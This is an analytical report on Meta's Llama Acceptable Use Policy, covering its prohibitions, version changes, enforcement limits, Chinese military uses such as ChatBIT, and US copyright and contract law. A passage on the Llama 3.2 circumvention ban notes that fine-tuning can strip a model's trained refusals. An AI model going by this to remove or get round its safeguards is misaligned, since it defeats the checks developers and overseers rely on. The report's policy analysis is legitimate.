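# Meta's Llama Acceptable Use Policy: what it forbids and whether it can be enforced

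## What does the policy forbid, and how is it meant to bind someone who downloads Llama?

Llama is Meta's family of large language models, AI systems that produce text. Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023, Llama 3 in April 2024 and Llama 4 in April 2025, with smaller updates in between. The public can download these models, but only under a contract called the Llama Community License. This contract also commits the user to the Acceptable Use Policy, which lists the uses Meta forbids. Meta writes a new licence and policy for each version.

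Llama is an open-weight model, which means that Meta lets people download its weights, the numbers learned in training that make the model work. Anyone who has the file can run the model on their own machine, copy it for others, or change its behaviour by fine-tuning (training it further on new data), all without using Meta's servers. Many AI companies instead keep the weights on their own servers and let customers send in requests over the internet, so they can close a customer's account for misuse. Meta has no account to close, so it relies on the terms that came with the file. Many people have taken Llama on those terms. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (Klyman, 2024) reports more than 3,000 models under the Llama 2 licence on Hugging Face alone, a website where developers share AI models.

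Meta has promoted Llama as "open source", but the Open Source Initiative (OSI), which maintains the standard definition of that term, denies that Llama qualifies. OSI's *Meta’s LLaMa license is not Open Source* explains that the definition rules out limits on who may use a program or for what purpose, and that Meta's licence contains both. The licence requires any company with more than 700 million monthly users at the release date to ask Meta for a separate licence, and the policy limits the purposes for which Llama may be used. OSI made the same objection to the Llama 3 versions in *Meta’s LLaMa license is still not Open Source*, and in January 2025 the Free Software Foundation told people not to use software under the Llama 3.1 licence at all (Slashdot's *FSF*, 2025). OpenUK (2023), a non-profit for Britain's open technology sector, backed the Llama 2 licence on the day of release and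 wondered whether the policy might guide future codes of conduct for AI. Meta no longer claims the label in its *Troubleshooting & FAQ*, which answers the question of whether Llama is open source by saying that the models come under a "bespoke commercial license".

### From download to contract

On Hugging Face, a visitor who wants Llama 2 must log in and share contact details with Meta on a page that also shows the licence. Under Meta's *Llama 2 Community License Agreement*, a user accepts by clicking "I Accept" or by using or distributing "any portion or element" of the model or its documentation. The second route covers people who get the weights from a colleague or a mirror site and never see Meta's button. On Meta's terms, they agree by running the model. An authorised employee can accept for a whole company. Users in the European Economic Area or Switzerland contract with Meta's Irish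 subsidiary, and everyone else contracts with Meta Platforms, Inc.

The licence gives the user free, worldwide permission to use, copy, modify and distribute the model. One clause requires the user to obey applicable law and to "adhere to" the policy, which is published at a separate web address. The same clause makes the policy part of the licence ("incorporated by reference"). This common drafting device gives an outside document the same force as the contract's own text, so a breach of the policy is a breach of the licence.

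Anyone who passes on the weights, or a fine-tuned version of them, must include a copy of the licence. Copies of the original materials also need a short notice file that names the licence. These requirements are meant to keep the terms attached to the model each time it is shared. The licence does not require distributors to check how recipients use the model. The policy comes closer to requiring this, because in its opening line users promise not to use Llama for the listed purposes "or allow others to use" it for them. Meta does not define "allow". A company that knowingly hosts Llama for fraudsters would surely break this promise. It is much less clear whether a hobbyist would break it by uploading a fine-tuned model that a stranger then misuses.

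If a user breaches the agreement, Meta "may terminate" it, and the user must then delete the model and stop using it. A licensee who sues anyone on the ground that Llama infringes the licensee's own intellectual property loses the licence automatically from the day of filing, but building a weapon with Llama does not end the licence automatically. The user also agrees to indemnify Meta, which means bearing the cost if a third party brings a claim over the user's use of the model. California law governs the agreement, and the California courts have exclusive jurisdiction. Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License Agreement* (2024) and *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* (2025) keep these terms nearly word for word and add a requirement that products containing Llama display "Built with Llama".

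### What the list contains

The list is long by industry standards. Klyman sorted the policies of 30 AI developers into 127 kinds of prohibited use and found 44 of them in Meta's policy for Llama 2. Among developers who release their weights, Meta tied with Stability AI for the most, and the average was 24.5. Anthropic, which does not release its weights, had 69. Klyman suggests that open developers have long lists because they often cannot enforce a ban against individuals, so adding one may be little burden to them.

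Meta's *Llama 2 Acceptable Use Policy* sorts its prohibitions into four groups. The largest covers breaking the law or violating other people's rights. It lists terrorism, the exploitation of children, human trafficking, harassment, discrimination in jobs, credit and housing, practising a profession without a licence, misuse of personal data, infringement of third-party rights, malware and, as a catch-all, "any other criminal activity". OSI asked what a user should do under this part when the laws of two countries conflict, or when a law is unjust. The policy covers neither case. On a literal reading, a human rights group breaches the policy if it uses Llama to write leaflets in a country where the leaflets are illegal.

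Another group covers activities that risk death or bodily harm, from military work to self-harm. A third covers deliberate deception: fraud, disinformation, defamation, spam, impersonation, fake reviews, and passing off Llama's output as a human's. Meta's FAQ makes this third group less clear. The group's heading refers to people who "intentionally deceive or mislead", but the FAQ defines disinformation as false or misleading information that is intended to deceive "(or does)", which would cover honest mistakes.

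The remaining group is a single line aimed at people who build products. They must "appropriately disclose" to end users any known dangers of their AI system. Meta does not specify what counts as appropriate disclosure or how serious a danger must be to require it.

Klyman found that nine developers ban the use of their models for political campaigning or lobbying, but Meta does not. Meta is also not among the five developers Klyman found to ban certain kinds of surveillance, though its policy's items on espionage and personal data cover some of the same ground.

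### Military work, espionage and weapons

The item that has drawn most attention is in the group on death and injury. It covers "Military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage", as well as materials or activities subject to ITAR, the US State Department's rules controlling exports of arms and related technical data.

ITAR is the only one of these terms with a clear boundary, because the US government publishes a list of the items ITAR controls. The ban still covers more than arms smuggling. An arms maker with a valid export licence handles material "subject to" ITAR, so its lawful business is banned too. "Nuclear industries" includes civilian power stations as well as bombs. The policy does not define "espionage" or distinguish a state's intelligence service from a firm that spies on a competitor.

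"Military" is the hardest of these terms to interpret. An army might want to use Llama to schedule dental appointments. The group's heading limits the ban to activities that "present a risk of death or bodily harm", and this use presents very little risk. But the heading continues with "including use of Llama 2 related to the following", and the first word that follows is "Military". The list could be read as examples of dangerous activities, which would allow the scheduling, or as subjects Meta has already judged too dangerous, which would forbid it. The second reading fits the grammar slightly better and matches how Meta treats infrastructure, as the Burlington example below shows. A cautious government lawyer would ask Meta first. Meta's FAQ gives an address where government agencies, researchers and others can request permission for prohibited uses, and Meta decides case by case.

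The policy lists "Guns and illegal weapons (including weapon development)" as a separate item. On the stricter reading, this covers even legal guns, so a licensed gun shop that puts a Llama chatbot on its website would break the policy. Other weapons seem to be covered only if they are illegal. It is less clear whether "weapon development" means developing illegal weapons or any weapon. This hardly matters for a defence contractor, because the policy's references to "military" and ITAR would cover its work anyway.

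In 2024, only seven of the 30 developers Klyman examined explicitly prohibited weapons-related content. Klyman also noted that OpenAI had reportedly deleted a line on "military and warfare" from its policy that January. Meta kept its own ban in every version of its policy up to Llama 4.

### The operation of critical infrastructure

A later item in the same group bars the "operation of critical infrastructure, transportation technologies, or heavy machinery". This applies to people who lawfully run a power grid, for example, rather than to attackers, who don't operate the grid in any normal sense. Attacks fall under the items on terrorism, crime and malware, the last of which extends to anything that could impair a computer system. Meta gives no reason for the ban on operation, but it is probably there because language models make mistakes, and a mistake in a control room can kill people.

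Meta explains the item in its FAQ with an example. An electric company that manages the grid and the electricity supply for the City of Burlington is considering Llama "to assist in the management" of the grid, which both the company and the city regard as critical infrastructure. Meta says the policy prohibits this, even though Llama would only assist, presumably with human staff still in charge. Meta bases its answer on the subject matter and does not ask whether this particular use would put anyone in danger.

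The FAQ also covers companies with special status as operators of critical infrastructure, such as those registered under Germany's BSI Act, a law on information security. They may use Llama as long as the use is "not related to the operation" of the infrastructure, and no certificate exempts them from this limit. By this logic, the Burlington utility could use Llama to draft its job advertisements but not to balance the load on its lines.

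Much of a utility's work falls between those two. Forecasting tomorrow's demand, summarising maintenance logs and answering calls during a power cut are all somewhat "related to" operation, and Meta has not said how closely related a use must be to be forbidden. Its definition of critical infrastructure is also loose, covering whatever governments consider essential to society and the economy, with highways, bridges, tunnels, utilities, "etc." as examples. The FAQ does not define transportation technologies or heavy machinery, so the maker of a car's voice assistant has to guess whether its product counts.

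The military item has no limiting word like "operation," so the text contains no exemption for an army's billing office, although a power company's billing office may use Llama.

OSI objects that this part of the policy shuts out good uses along with bad ones. Its examples are critical infrastructure and the item on "regulated/controlled substances", which, read literally, covers a hospital pharmacy as well as a drug dealer. It also argues more broadly that nobody can know in advance what a technology will be good for. The Linux kernel, the core of a free operating system, ended up in medical devices, airplanes and rockets because its licence didn't forbid those uses. This argument is strong against a permanent ban but weaker against one that Meta can revise with every new model. However, Meta has so far left the infrastructure ban unchanged.

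### What changed between Llama 2 and Llama 4

The prohibitions have changed in substance only once across the five texts compared here, in September 2024.

| Version | Date of licence | Change to the prohibitions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | July 18, 2023 | Original list |
| Llama 3 | April 18, 2024 | None |
| Llama 3.1 | July 23, 2024 | None |
| Llama 3.2 | September 25, 2024 | Biological and chemical weapons statutes; ban on circumventing safety measures; item on third-party tools; new wording on personal data |
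| Llama 4 | April 5, 2025 | None |

Meta's *Llama 3 Acceptable Use Policy* and its *Llama 3.1 Acceptable Use Policy*, the latter in a copy on Hugging Face, repeat the Llama 2 list with the model's name changed. Meta did change the licence with Llama 3.1. Kyle E. Mitchell's marked-up comparison, *Llama 3 versus LLama 3.1 License Terms* (2024), shows that Meta removed a clause that barred using Llama or its output to improve other language models. Developers may now do that if they put "Llama" at the start of the new model's name.

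The September 2024 additions appear in the policy on the download page for one of the new models, Meta's *Llama 3.2 11B Vision*. Meta added materials and activities subject to two US statutes, the Biological Weapons Anti-Terrorism Act of 1989 and the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1997, to the military item. This probably made little difference to what a user may do, because using Llama 2 to make a nerve agent already breached the items on illegal weapons and on crime.

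The ban on circumvention, which applies from Llama 3.2 on, was a bigger step. It forbids users to "intentionally circumvent or remove" limits on use and other safeguards, to help anyone else do so, or to switch on functions that Meta has disabled. Meta trains its chat models to refuse some requests, and fine-tuning can remove the refusals. Earlier policies did not forbid this if the model was then used for something permitted. Under the ban, removing the refusals is itself a breach, with no stated exception for researchers who test safeguards. The clause is in tension with the licence, which grants a general right to modify the model. Because the clause says "intentionally", a developer whose fine-tuning weakens the refusals by accident would seem not to breach it. Meta left that word out of the matching clause in its policy for Chameleon, another of its models.

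The item on third-party tools became a fifth group. It forbids users from having Llama "interact with" outside tools, models or software designed to produce unlawful content or engage in "unlawful or harmful conduct". It also forbids them from presenting the output of such tools as Meta's. The policy does not define "harmful", and "interact" is broad enough to cover a security team that uses Llama to examine criminal software.

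Meta also reworded the item on personal data, which now mentions information about a person's identity. It withheld the rights to its multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, from individuals and companies based in the European Union. Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy*, as hosted by the software company Wind River, has the same prohibitions as the Llama 3.2 text.

### Could a new policy bind an old download?

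Each of these policies includes a web address for "the most recent copy of this policy", and the licence incorporates the policy at that address. If Meta added a prohibition to that page tomorrow, a company that downloaded Llama 3 in May 2024 might find that a product it had already built was now in breach.

The phrase "most recent copy" suggests that Meta expected to make changes, and Meta does edit these documents in place. The Llama 3.2 licence on its developer site and the copy on Hugging Face are both dated September 25, 2024, but they give different addresses for the policy. This edit is trivial and shows only that the page can change without a new date.

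The case that later versions of the policy do not bind existing licensees looks stronger. The licence does not reserve a right to amend the policy, set out a procedure for giving notice of changes, or treat continued use as consent. Telling people where to find the latest copy does not tell them that they will be bound by it. Meta's conduct also supports this reading. When it wanted to ban circumvention, it added the ban to the policy for Llama 3.2, and its page for Llama 3 still has the original list. Under either reading, removing the refusals from Llama 3 today does not by itself break any rule, but doing the same to Llama 3.2 or Llama 4 is a breach.

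## Can Meta detect or stop a forbidden use?

Meta cannot see what people do with a Llama model once they have downloaded it. Meta confirms in its FAQ that it has no access to what people type into a downloaded model, what the model produces, or the services other companies build with Llama. The only exceptions are material that users send to Meta or publish themselves. A company that hosts its own model can scan customers' requests for signs of fraud or weapons work. Klyman compares this to social media moderation, and calls strict enforcement "near impossible" when a model runs on the user's own machine.

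Meta gives this answer to reassure customers about privacy. A hospital may choose Llama because patient records don't have to leave the building. The same privacy also protects people who use Llama for fraud.

Hosting a model does not stop every misuse. Haver (2025) judged in *Artificial Eyes*, a threat report for the security company Recorded Future, that China's military and defence industry had very likely built intelligence tools with models from Meta and OpenAI, which offers most of its models only as a hosted service. But a host that discovers such a customer can at least cut off access.

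### What Meta can still do

The policy lists an email address for reporting violations. This helps only if an outsider notices a violation and knows that Llama is involved. Someone who receives a scam message usually can't tell whether a model wrote it, or which one.

Meta can also ask a website such as Hugging Face or GitHub to take down a file. This could work against a fine-tuned model that its maker openly advertises for a forbidden purpose, but it would not remove copies that people have already downloaded.

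Cloud companies have more control because many customers use Llama on servers run by Amazon, Microsoft or Google instead of downloading it. Amazon makes customers of its Bedrock service accept a separate agreement for each model, and Klyman notes that these agreements often refer to the developer's policy. But Klyman found it unclear whether cloud companies have to enforce these policies, and doubted they have the expertise to enforce rules stricter than their own.

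Meta can end a user's licence or sue. To sue, it would have to identify the user, prove that the model is Llama, and have a good legal claim, which depends partly on whether copyright protects model weights.

Meta also builds some of the policy into the model. Klyman points out that the harms Meta trained Llama 2's chat version to avoid closely match the policy's list of forbidden uses. This safeguard comes with the downloaded model, but users can remove it by fine-tuning.

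Better tools might help Meta find violations. McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2025), in *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use Clauses*, support licences that restrict use but describe the tools for tracking adherence as "severely lacking". Automated scans of published code can show that a program uses a restricted model, but they are much worse at showing what it uses the model for, which is mostly what the policy restricts. McDuff and colleagues suggest a public forum for complaints, watermarks (hidden patterns in a model's output) and fingerprints (signs that identify a model even after someone has altered it). Someone who controls the software that runs the model can often switch a watermark off. A fingerprint could confirm that a chatbot runs on Llama, but only once someone has reason to check it.

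### The leak of the first LLaMA

In February 2023, before the policy existed, Meta released the first LLaMA for non-commercial research only, to people who applied for access. Within about a week, someone had posted the weights online for anyone to copy. In March, Meta tried to get the copies removed by sending takedown notices, which are demands under the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) that a website remove material said to infringe copyright.

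If a website removes someone's material because of a takedown notice, that person can contest the notice. The website can then restore the material unless the sender goes to court. Some recipients contested Meta's notices while copies kept spreading, and Meta gave up. In July 2023, it released Llama 2 to the public.

Finding unauthorized copies of the original LLaMA should have been easier than enforcing the policy, because nobody had permission to post the file. Most copies of Llama 2 and later models are legitimate, so Meta would have to find the copies and also find out what each holder is doing with them.

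### ChatBIT and other military projects

The best-known case of forbidden use is ChatBIT, a Llama model that Chinese researchers fine-tuned for military intelligence. Zhang, Li and colleagues described it in *Large language model-driven open-source intelligence cognition*, published in a Chinese defence journal in June 2024. The six researchers came from two civilian universities, the Beijing Institute of Technology and Minzu University, and from two institutes of the Academy of Military Science, the leading research body of the People's Liberation Army (PLA).

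They wanted a model that could answer questions about military intelligence from public sources, and they thought existing models invented facts too often. They collected about 100,000 dialogue records online and used them to fine-tune a Llama model with 13 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights). They compared the result, ChatBIT, with Vicuna-13B, another fine-tuned Llama model, on BLEU and ROUGE, which measure how closely an answer's wording matches a reference text. ChatBIT scored 1.6 to 3.2 points higher on the four measures they used.

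These results don't show that ChatBIT would be useful to an army, because a model can match the wording of a reference answer more closely and still get an important fact wrong. *PRC Adapts Meta's Llama for Military and Security AI Applications* (Cheung, 2024), an analysis for the Jamestown Foundation, a US research institute, repeats some of the researchers' examples. In one, ChatBIT correctly described the work of the US Army Research Laboratory and Vicuna did not. These examples are also weak evidence, because the researchers chose them. News reports also mention a figure of 90% of GPT-4's ability, but this was a claim about Vicuna, not ChatBIT.

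The project drew wide attention in November 2024, when Reuters published *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use on back of Meta's Llama* (Pomfret and Pang). Molly Montgomery, Meta's director of public policy, told Reuters that any PLA use of Meta's models was "unauthorized and contrary to our acceptable use policy". Joelle Pineau, a vice president of AI research at Meta, called the researchers' 100,000 records a "drop in the ocean" beside the trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) used to train most models. Her comparison understates the value of those records, because Meta had already done the original training, which needs huge datasets, and fine-tuning needs far less data.

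Nobody outside China seems to know whether the PLA has used ChatBIT. Zhang and colleagues hoped to extend it to planning, training and command decisions, but Pomfret and Pang found no statement that it had entered service and could not confirm what it could do. China's defence ministry and the researchers did not reply to Pomfret and Pang's questions. In June 2025, Haver still found it unclear how far the PLA would bring generative AI into its intelligence work, but judged that it had very likely also adopted models from the Chinese company DeepSeek by then.

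It is also unclear whether Meta did anything beyond condemning the project. GZERO Media wrote that Meta had taken "unspecified action against the developers", but Pomfret and Pang reported only that Meta said it had taken measures to prevent misuse. Days later, Meta announced that it would let US national security agencies use Llama, and Fortune (2024) called the timing "slightly awkward".

ChatBIT probably did not breach the policy itself, because it seems to be built on the first LLaMA, and the policy began with Llama 2. Accounts of the base model conflict. Pomfret and Pang name Llama 2 13B, as does Acen's *ChatBIT and the Militarisation of Open-Source AI* (2025). But Zhang and colleagues call it LLaMA-13B, the first model's name, and Haver and The Decoder's *Chinese military adapts Meta's AI model despite licensing restrictions* also leave out the "2". Some details in the accounts that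 name Llama 2 also fit the first model better. Pomfret and Pang date the base model's release to February 2023, five months before Llama 2 came out. Cheung says the base comes from Llama 2 but cites Meta's paper on the first LLaMA.

The research licence for the first LLaMA also banned military purposes, so neither set of terms permitted the project. But if the researchers used a leaked copy, they may never have accepted any licence from Meta.

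Two other Chinese projects more clearly breached the policy's ban on military use, because they used Llama 2 itself. Researchers at the Aviation Industry Corporation of China, a state defence company, used it to help plan how to jam enemy radar. Cheung reports that this improved the system's scores by about 25–31% in one simulation. Researchers at an institute under Norinco, a Chinese arms maker, worked with the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 on simulated forces for military exercises.

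Reporters and analysts learned of all three projects from papers the researchers had published under their own names. A team that kept its work secret would not be discovered this way, so the known cases are weak evidence of how many there are.

### What Meta discloses about enforcement

Meta publishes almost nothing about how it enforces the policy. Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) scores AI developers on how much they disclose. In the center's *Meta Transparency Report*, part of its December 2025 index, Meta earned points for stating who may use Llama and which uses it forbids. It scored zero on disclosing how it detects and responds to violations, on disclosing how often it acts, and on reporting misuse. An email address alone would not earn the point for reporting misuse, because CRFM also considers how quickly a company responds and whether it discloses the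 results.

CRFM gives the two enforcement points even to a company that admits it does not enforce its policy, so Meta's zeros show only that it has not disclosed whether it enforces its own. It may have warned users or ended licences privately. Many of its competitors were also silent in 2024, when Klyman found that only three of ten leading developers disclosed how they enforced their policies. But Klyman points out that social media companies regularly publish enforcement figures, and cites Meta's own report on removals from Instagram. Meta could at least publish how many reports it receives about Llama and what it does about them.

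### Does the policy work without enforcement?

In March 2024, Meta presented the policy as one of its safeguards in comments to the NTIA, a US telecommunications agency that was studying open-weight models. The policy could deter some misuse even if Meta never punishes anyone. Klyman argues that most companies and individuals are not bad actors and may follow a clear rule despite gaps in enforcement. Companies also tend to be more cautious than individuals, and it is easier to enforce terms against them. For example, a bank's lawyers will probably read the licence before the bank builds a product on Llama, and the bank is easy to find and has money to lose.

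Concern about Meta's terms led the Japanese research group LLM-jp to rebuild a training dataset. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (Liu, Kawahara and colleagues, 2026) explains that the group wanted to train its models on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages whose makers had used a Llama 3 model to help select them. LLM-jp worried that Llama's licence might therefore impose conditions on its own models, such as a required name or a separate agreement with Meta for large-scale use. It rebuilt the collection with another company's model, relabelling 450,000 documents and then sorting 24.5 billion, which took 128 high-end chips about a day and a half.

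This is good evidence that some developers obey licence terms without any threat from Meta. But the terms that worried LLM-jp were about names and user numbers, not forbidden uses. The group didn't want to build weapons, so its caution can't show that the policy prevents misuse.

Terms like Meta's may also influence what other developers and governments consider acceptable. McDuff and colleagues found use restrictions in 12.1% of the licences they examined on Hugging Face, and the licences of Llama, Google's Gemma and the research project BigScience had overlapping restrictions. They also quote a French government centre that prefers open models whose licences rule out unethical uses. The overlap shows some agreement about what to forbid, but it is not evidence that the restrictions change how users behave.

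Liu and colleagues released their own models without use restrictions. They argue that people who intend to misuse a model may ignore its licence, while responsible users must work out what a vague ban covers and may give up on useful projects. This objection is strongest for bans on lawful work, such as Meta's ban on operating critical infrastructure, and weaker for bans on fraud or child exploitation, where honest users have little doubt about what is forbidden.

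Safety researchers have a particular reason to worry, because studying a model may require getting it to do harmful things. Klyman cites a study by Longpre and colleagues, which found that none of seven major developers with acceptable use policies had a comprehensive exemption for researchers. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed a letter asking for a safe harbour, a promise not to punish research done in good faith. CRFM gave Meta a score of zero on whether it discloses its policy on legal action against such researchers, but gave it credit for a bug bounty programme, which rewards people who report flaws.

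The threat to Llama researchers is smaller in one way, since Meta can't shut them out of a model they have already downloaded. But from Llama 3.2 on, removing the safeguards is a breach, and researchers are much easier to catch than criminals because they usually publish what they did. Meta considers requests for permission, but a researcher who plans to criticise Llama may not want to ask.

Another danger is that governments and the public will mistake the policy for a working control. Cheung calls Llama's restrictions "paper tigers" that fail to hold the PLA accountable. Klyman notes that the EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to disclose their acceptable use policies to regulators, but not to enforce them. Cheung's criticism sets a very hard test, though, because a policy that fails to stop a foreign army may still stop a company such as a bank from misusing the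 model.

### When the terms get lost

The policy can deter a cautious company only if the company knows about it. Meta's licence requires anyone who passes on Llama to include a copy of the terms, but developers often ignore rules of this kind.

*From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025) traced models from Hugging Face into software on GitHub, a site where developers share code. Some of the models had licences written for machine learning, which often restrict use. Only 0.4% of the software built on those models kept a licence of that kind, and most of it carried a permissive licence, which allows almost any use. The paper gives no separate figure for Llama. Its figure also probably overstates how often restrictions are lost, because a developer may put a permissive licence on their own code while the model it downloads stays under Meta's terms. But someone who reads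 only the licence on the code would not learn of Meta's policy.

In a later audit, *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, the same research group (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) checked whether 4,077 models included their licence texts. Each model was labelled with one of three common permissive licences, all of which require people who share the work to include the licence text, but 95.8% of the models lacked the full text. Even among models with complete paperwork, only 5.75% of links to applications preserved the copyright notice. The researchers suggest that Hugging Face's design contributes to this, because developers there tend to declare a licence as a label on the model's page instead of adding the document. Large companies also omit the text, and none of the Meta releases in the sample included it in full.

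That audit did not cover Llama's licence, and Meta's own Llama pages show the terms. The risk is greater with the many fine-tuned versions that other people upload, often to the same website and with the same habits. According to *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), models on Hugging Face tend to carry more permissive licences than the models they derive from, and developers replace restrictive licences, including Llama's. A company could therefore find a fine-tuned Llama model labelled with a permissive licence and build a forbidden product in good faith, although under Meta's terms it would still have accepted the policy.

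## Would a court enforce the policy?

Meta relies on copyright in the weights and the contract in the licence to act against someone who misuses Llama. In *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2025), Peter Henderson, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Mark Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, doubt that either gives Meta much control. When they wrote, they knew of no AI developer that had sued to enforce rules on responsible use, even where the misuse was obvious. For example, licences for open-weight image models commonly forbid making fake nude pictures of real people, but the San Francisco City Attorney, not a developer, sued websites that used such models to make them.

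### Does Meta own a copyright in the weights?

US copyright protects only works with a human author. The Copyright Office compares a prompt to instructions for a hired artist: the user describes what they want, but the machine determines how it is carried out, so the user is not the author of the result. Henderson and Lemley think the same reasoning applies to weights. Meta's engineers choose the training data and methods, but an automated process then sets billions of numbers, and nobody at Meta decides what each number should be.

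The rule that copyright requires a human author looks secure. *AI Copyright Law Shifts With Rulings and Settlements* (Mills, 2026) reports that the Supreme Court declined in March 2026 to hear *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, a challenge to the rule. But that case concerned a picture that its owner said a machine had made alone, so it doesn't settle how much human choice would be enough for copyright to protect a model's weights.

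Copyright also excludes processes and methods of operation, whatever form they take. Weights may fall under this exclusion because they only determine which calculations a computer performs. *Shadow Derivatives* (McCabe, 2026) cites law professor Alan Rozenshtein's view that weights function "solely as machine-readable instructions". Rozenshtein was writing about free speech, but his description also supports the argument against copyright.

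Meta's best reply is that copyright already protects some files that only machines read. In *Apple v. Franklin* (1983), a federal appeals court held that copyright covers object code, the ones and zeros that a computer runs. People who download Llama also copy the whole file, not only a useful method from it. Henderson and Lemley answer that object code is a translation of something a programmer wrote by hand, whereas nobody wrote the weights. Their answer is good, but they cite no US ruling on a developer's copyright in its own weights, so Meta could still persuade a court that its engineers' choices are creative enough for copyright.

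Meta could also claim copyright in the weights as a compilation of the training data. But developers generally don't own that data, and the argument would help authors who are suing AI companies for storing their books in models. Copyright more plausibly covers the software Meta supplies for running Llama, but users can run the weights with other software.

A Chinese court has protected a model's weights without relying on copyright. The company behind the video app Douyin had trained a model that turns selfies into cartoon characters, and a rival, Yiruike, used its architecture and parameters in another app. National Law Review's *Beijing Intellectual Property Court* (2025) explains that the court ruled this unfair competition in March 2025 because Douyin had invested heavily in the model and gained a commercial advantage from it. The court held that copyright law did not protect the model.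 That September, China's Supreme People's Court included a case on model weights in a list meant to make lower courts' rulings more consistent (National Law Review, *China's Supreme People's Court Releases Typical Cases of Unfair Competition in 2025*, 2025). The Beijing court's reasoning fits a company whose rival has copied its model without permission, but it is harder to apply to Meta, which gives its weights away, or to a user who doesn't compete with Meta.

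Henderson and Lemley also cite scholars who doubt that copyright protects weights under EU and Canadian law. Some better-known European cases, *Getty Images v. Stability AI* in London and those brought by the music-rights society GEMA in Germany, are about whether a model contains other people's works, not whether a developer owns its weights.

### When is a breach an infringement?

Even if Meta has a copyright, breaking the policy may not infringe it. US courts distinguish between conditions, which limit what a copyright licence permits, and covenants, which are promises. A user who breaks a condition may be copying without permission, which is infringement, while a user who breaks a covenant has only breached a contract. The difference affects what Meta could win, because a copyright owner who registered the work in time can claim damages set by statute without proving a loss, but someone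 who sues over a contract usually has to prove one.

*Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008) was about free software for controlling model trains. Its licence let people copy and change the code if they credited the authors and noted their changes. A company used some of the code without doing so. The Federal Circuit, a US appeals court, held that these terms were conditions, so the programmer could sue for copyright infringement. Open-source licences rely heavily on this principle.

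*MDY v. Blizzard* (2010) reached the opposite result on a ban that looks more like Meta's. Blizzard, which makes World of Warcraft, forbade players to use bots, and MDY sold a bot that played the game for them. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, held that the ban was a covenant. Breaching it was not copyright infringement, because a breach infringes only if it is connected to one of the copyright owner's exclusive rights, such as copying or distribution, and playing with a bot had no such connection.

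Most of the policy's terms would probably count as covenants under this test. Using Llama to write scam messages involves the same copying as using it to write recipes, and Meta objects only to the purpose. The duty to include the licence when sharing the weights is closer to the terms in *Jacobsen*, because it concerns distribution.

Meta can avoid this problem by ending the licence of someone who breaches the policy, which would make any later copying unlicensed. But that copying would be infringement only if Meta has a copyright in the weights. Takedown notices have the same weakness, because the sender must claim a copyright.

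### Can Meta rely on the contract instead?

Meta doesn't need a copyright to make a contract. US courts generally enforce agreements that require a click, so someone who clicks "I Accept" on Meta's page has almost certainly formed a contract. The licence also treats using Llama as acceptance, but a court is much less likely to enforce the terms against someone who never saw them. Henderson and Lemley note that the Ninth Circuit doesn't enforce terms that merely appear somewhere on a website.

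Meta has already lost a case in which it tried to extend its terms this way. It sued Bright Data, which collects data from websites, for breaching the terms of Facebook and Instagram. A federal court in California rejected the claim in January 2024 because Bright Data could collect public posts without logging in to an account subject to the terms.

A contract also binds only the people who agreed to it, whereas copyright applies to everyone. If a user re-uploads Llama without the licence, a stranger who downloads that copy hasn't agreed to anything with Meta. Courts have sometimes enforced terms that come with software, but those rulings are hard to apply to a copy whose terms have been removed.

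Even someone who agreed to the licence may have a defence called copyright preemption. Contracts come under state law, and the federal Copyright Act displaces state-law rights that are equivalent to copyright. The defence can apply even to material that copyright doesn't protect, such as facts and ideas. Congress left these free for everyone, and a company could otherwise undo that choice through its standard terms. Most courts ask whether the state claim has an "extra element" that makes it different in kind from a copyright claim.

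Courts disagree about whether the agreement itself is such an element. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), a man bought a telephone directory on CD-ROM and put the listings online commercially, although its licence forbade commercial use. The Seventh Circuit enforced the licence while assuming that copyright didn't protect the listings. It reasoned that a contract binds only its parties, while copyright applies to everyone. On this view, copyright law almost never overrides a contract.

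The Second Circuit rejected this kind of claim in *Genius v. Google* (2022). Genius, a website where fans transcribe song lyrics, accused Google of copying the transcriptions and showing them in search results. Genius didn't own the lyrics, so it sued for breach of its terms of service. The court held that Genius was trying to control copying, which copyright law governs.

Judge William Alsup used a broader test in *X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024), another case about collecting public posts. He asked whether enforcing X's terms would obstruct the purposes of copyright law, and found that it would. X wanted to exclude others from posts that belonged to its users, to prevent fair use (copying that the law allows without permission), and to control information that Congress had left free. He objected to "a massive regime of adhesive terms", take-it-or-leave-it terms imposed on huge numbers of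 people, and contrasted it with a contract negotiated by two sophisticated parties. Meta's licence is also a take-it-or-leave-it contract.

Meta's licence gives California's courts exclusive jurisdiction, and the law there is unsettled. Henderson and Lemley say that the Ninth Circuit "perhaps" rejects the *ProCD* approach, but they also cite a 2017 article that lists the Ninth Circuit among the courts that follow it. Alsup's decision doesn't bind other judges, because he sat in a trial court.

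### The case for enforcing bans on harmful use

Other lawyers take AI companies' terms more seriously. Newman and Sawicki (2026) argue in *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI* that these terms have far-reaching implications for US law, even though very few users read them. Even Henderson and Lemley accept that some rules on responsible use might be enforceable against a user who agreed to them, especially in courts that follow *ProCD*.

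Henderson and Lemley expect bans on impersonation or malware to survive preemption more easily than bans on competition, such as the Llama 2 clause against using the model's output to improve rival models. A ban on competition restricts copying to protect the developer's business, while a ban on impersonation or malware is meant to prevent harm to other people, which a court could treat as the extra element. The Ninth Circuit made a similar distinction when it let surfers sue Abercrombie & Fitch under state law for using a photograph of them in an advertising campaign, because they objected to the use of their identities and not just to the copying of the photograph. Alsup also thought that state privacy laws should survive preemption, and Henderson and Lemley argue that bans on deceiving people should survive for similar reasons.

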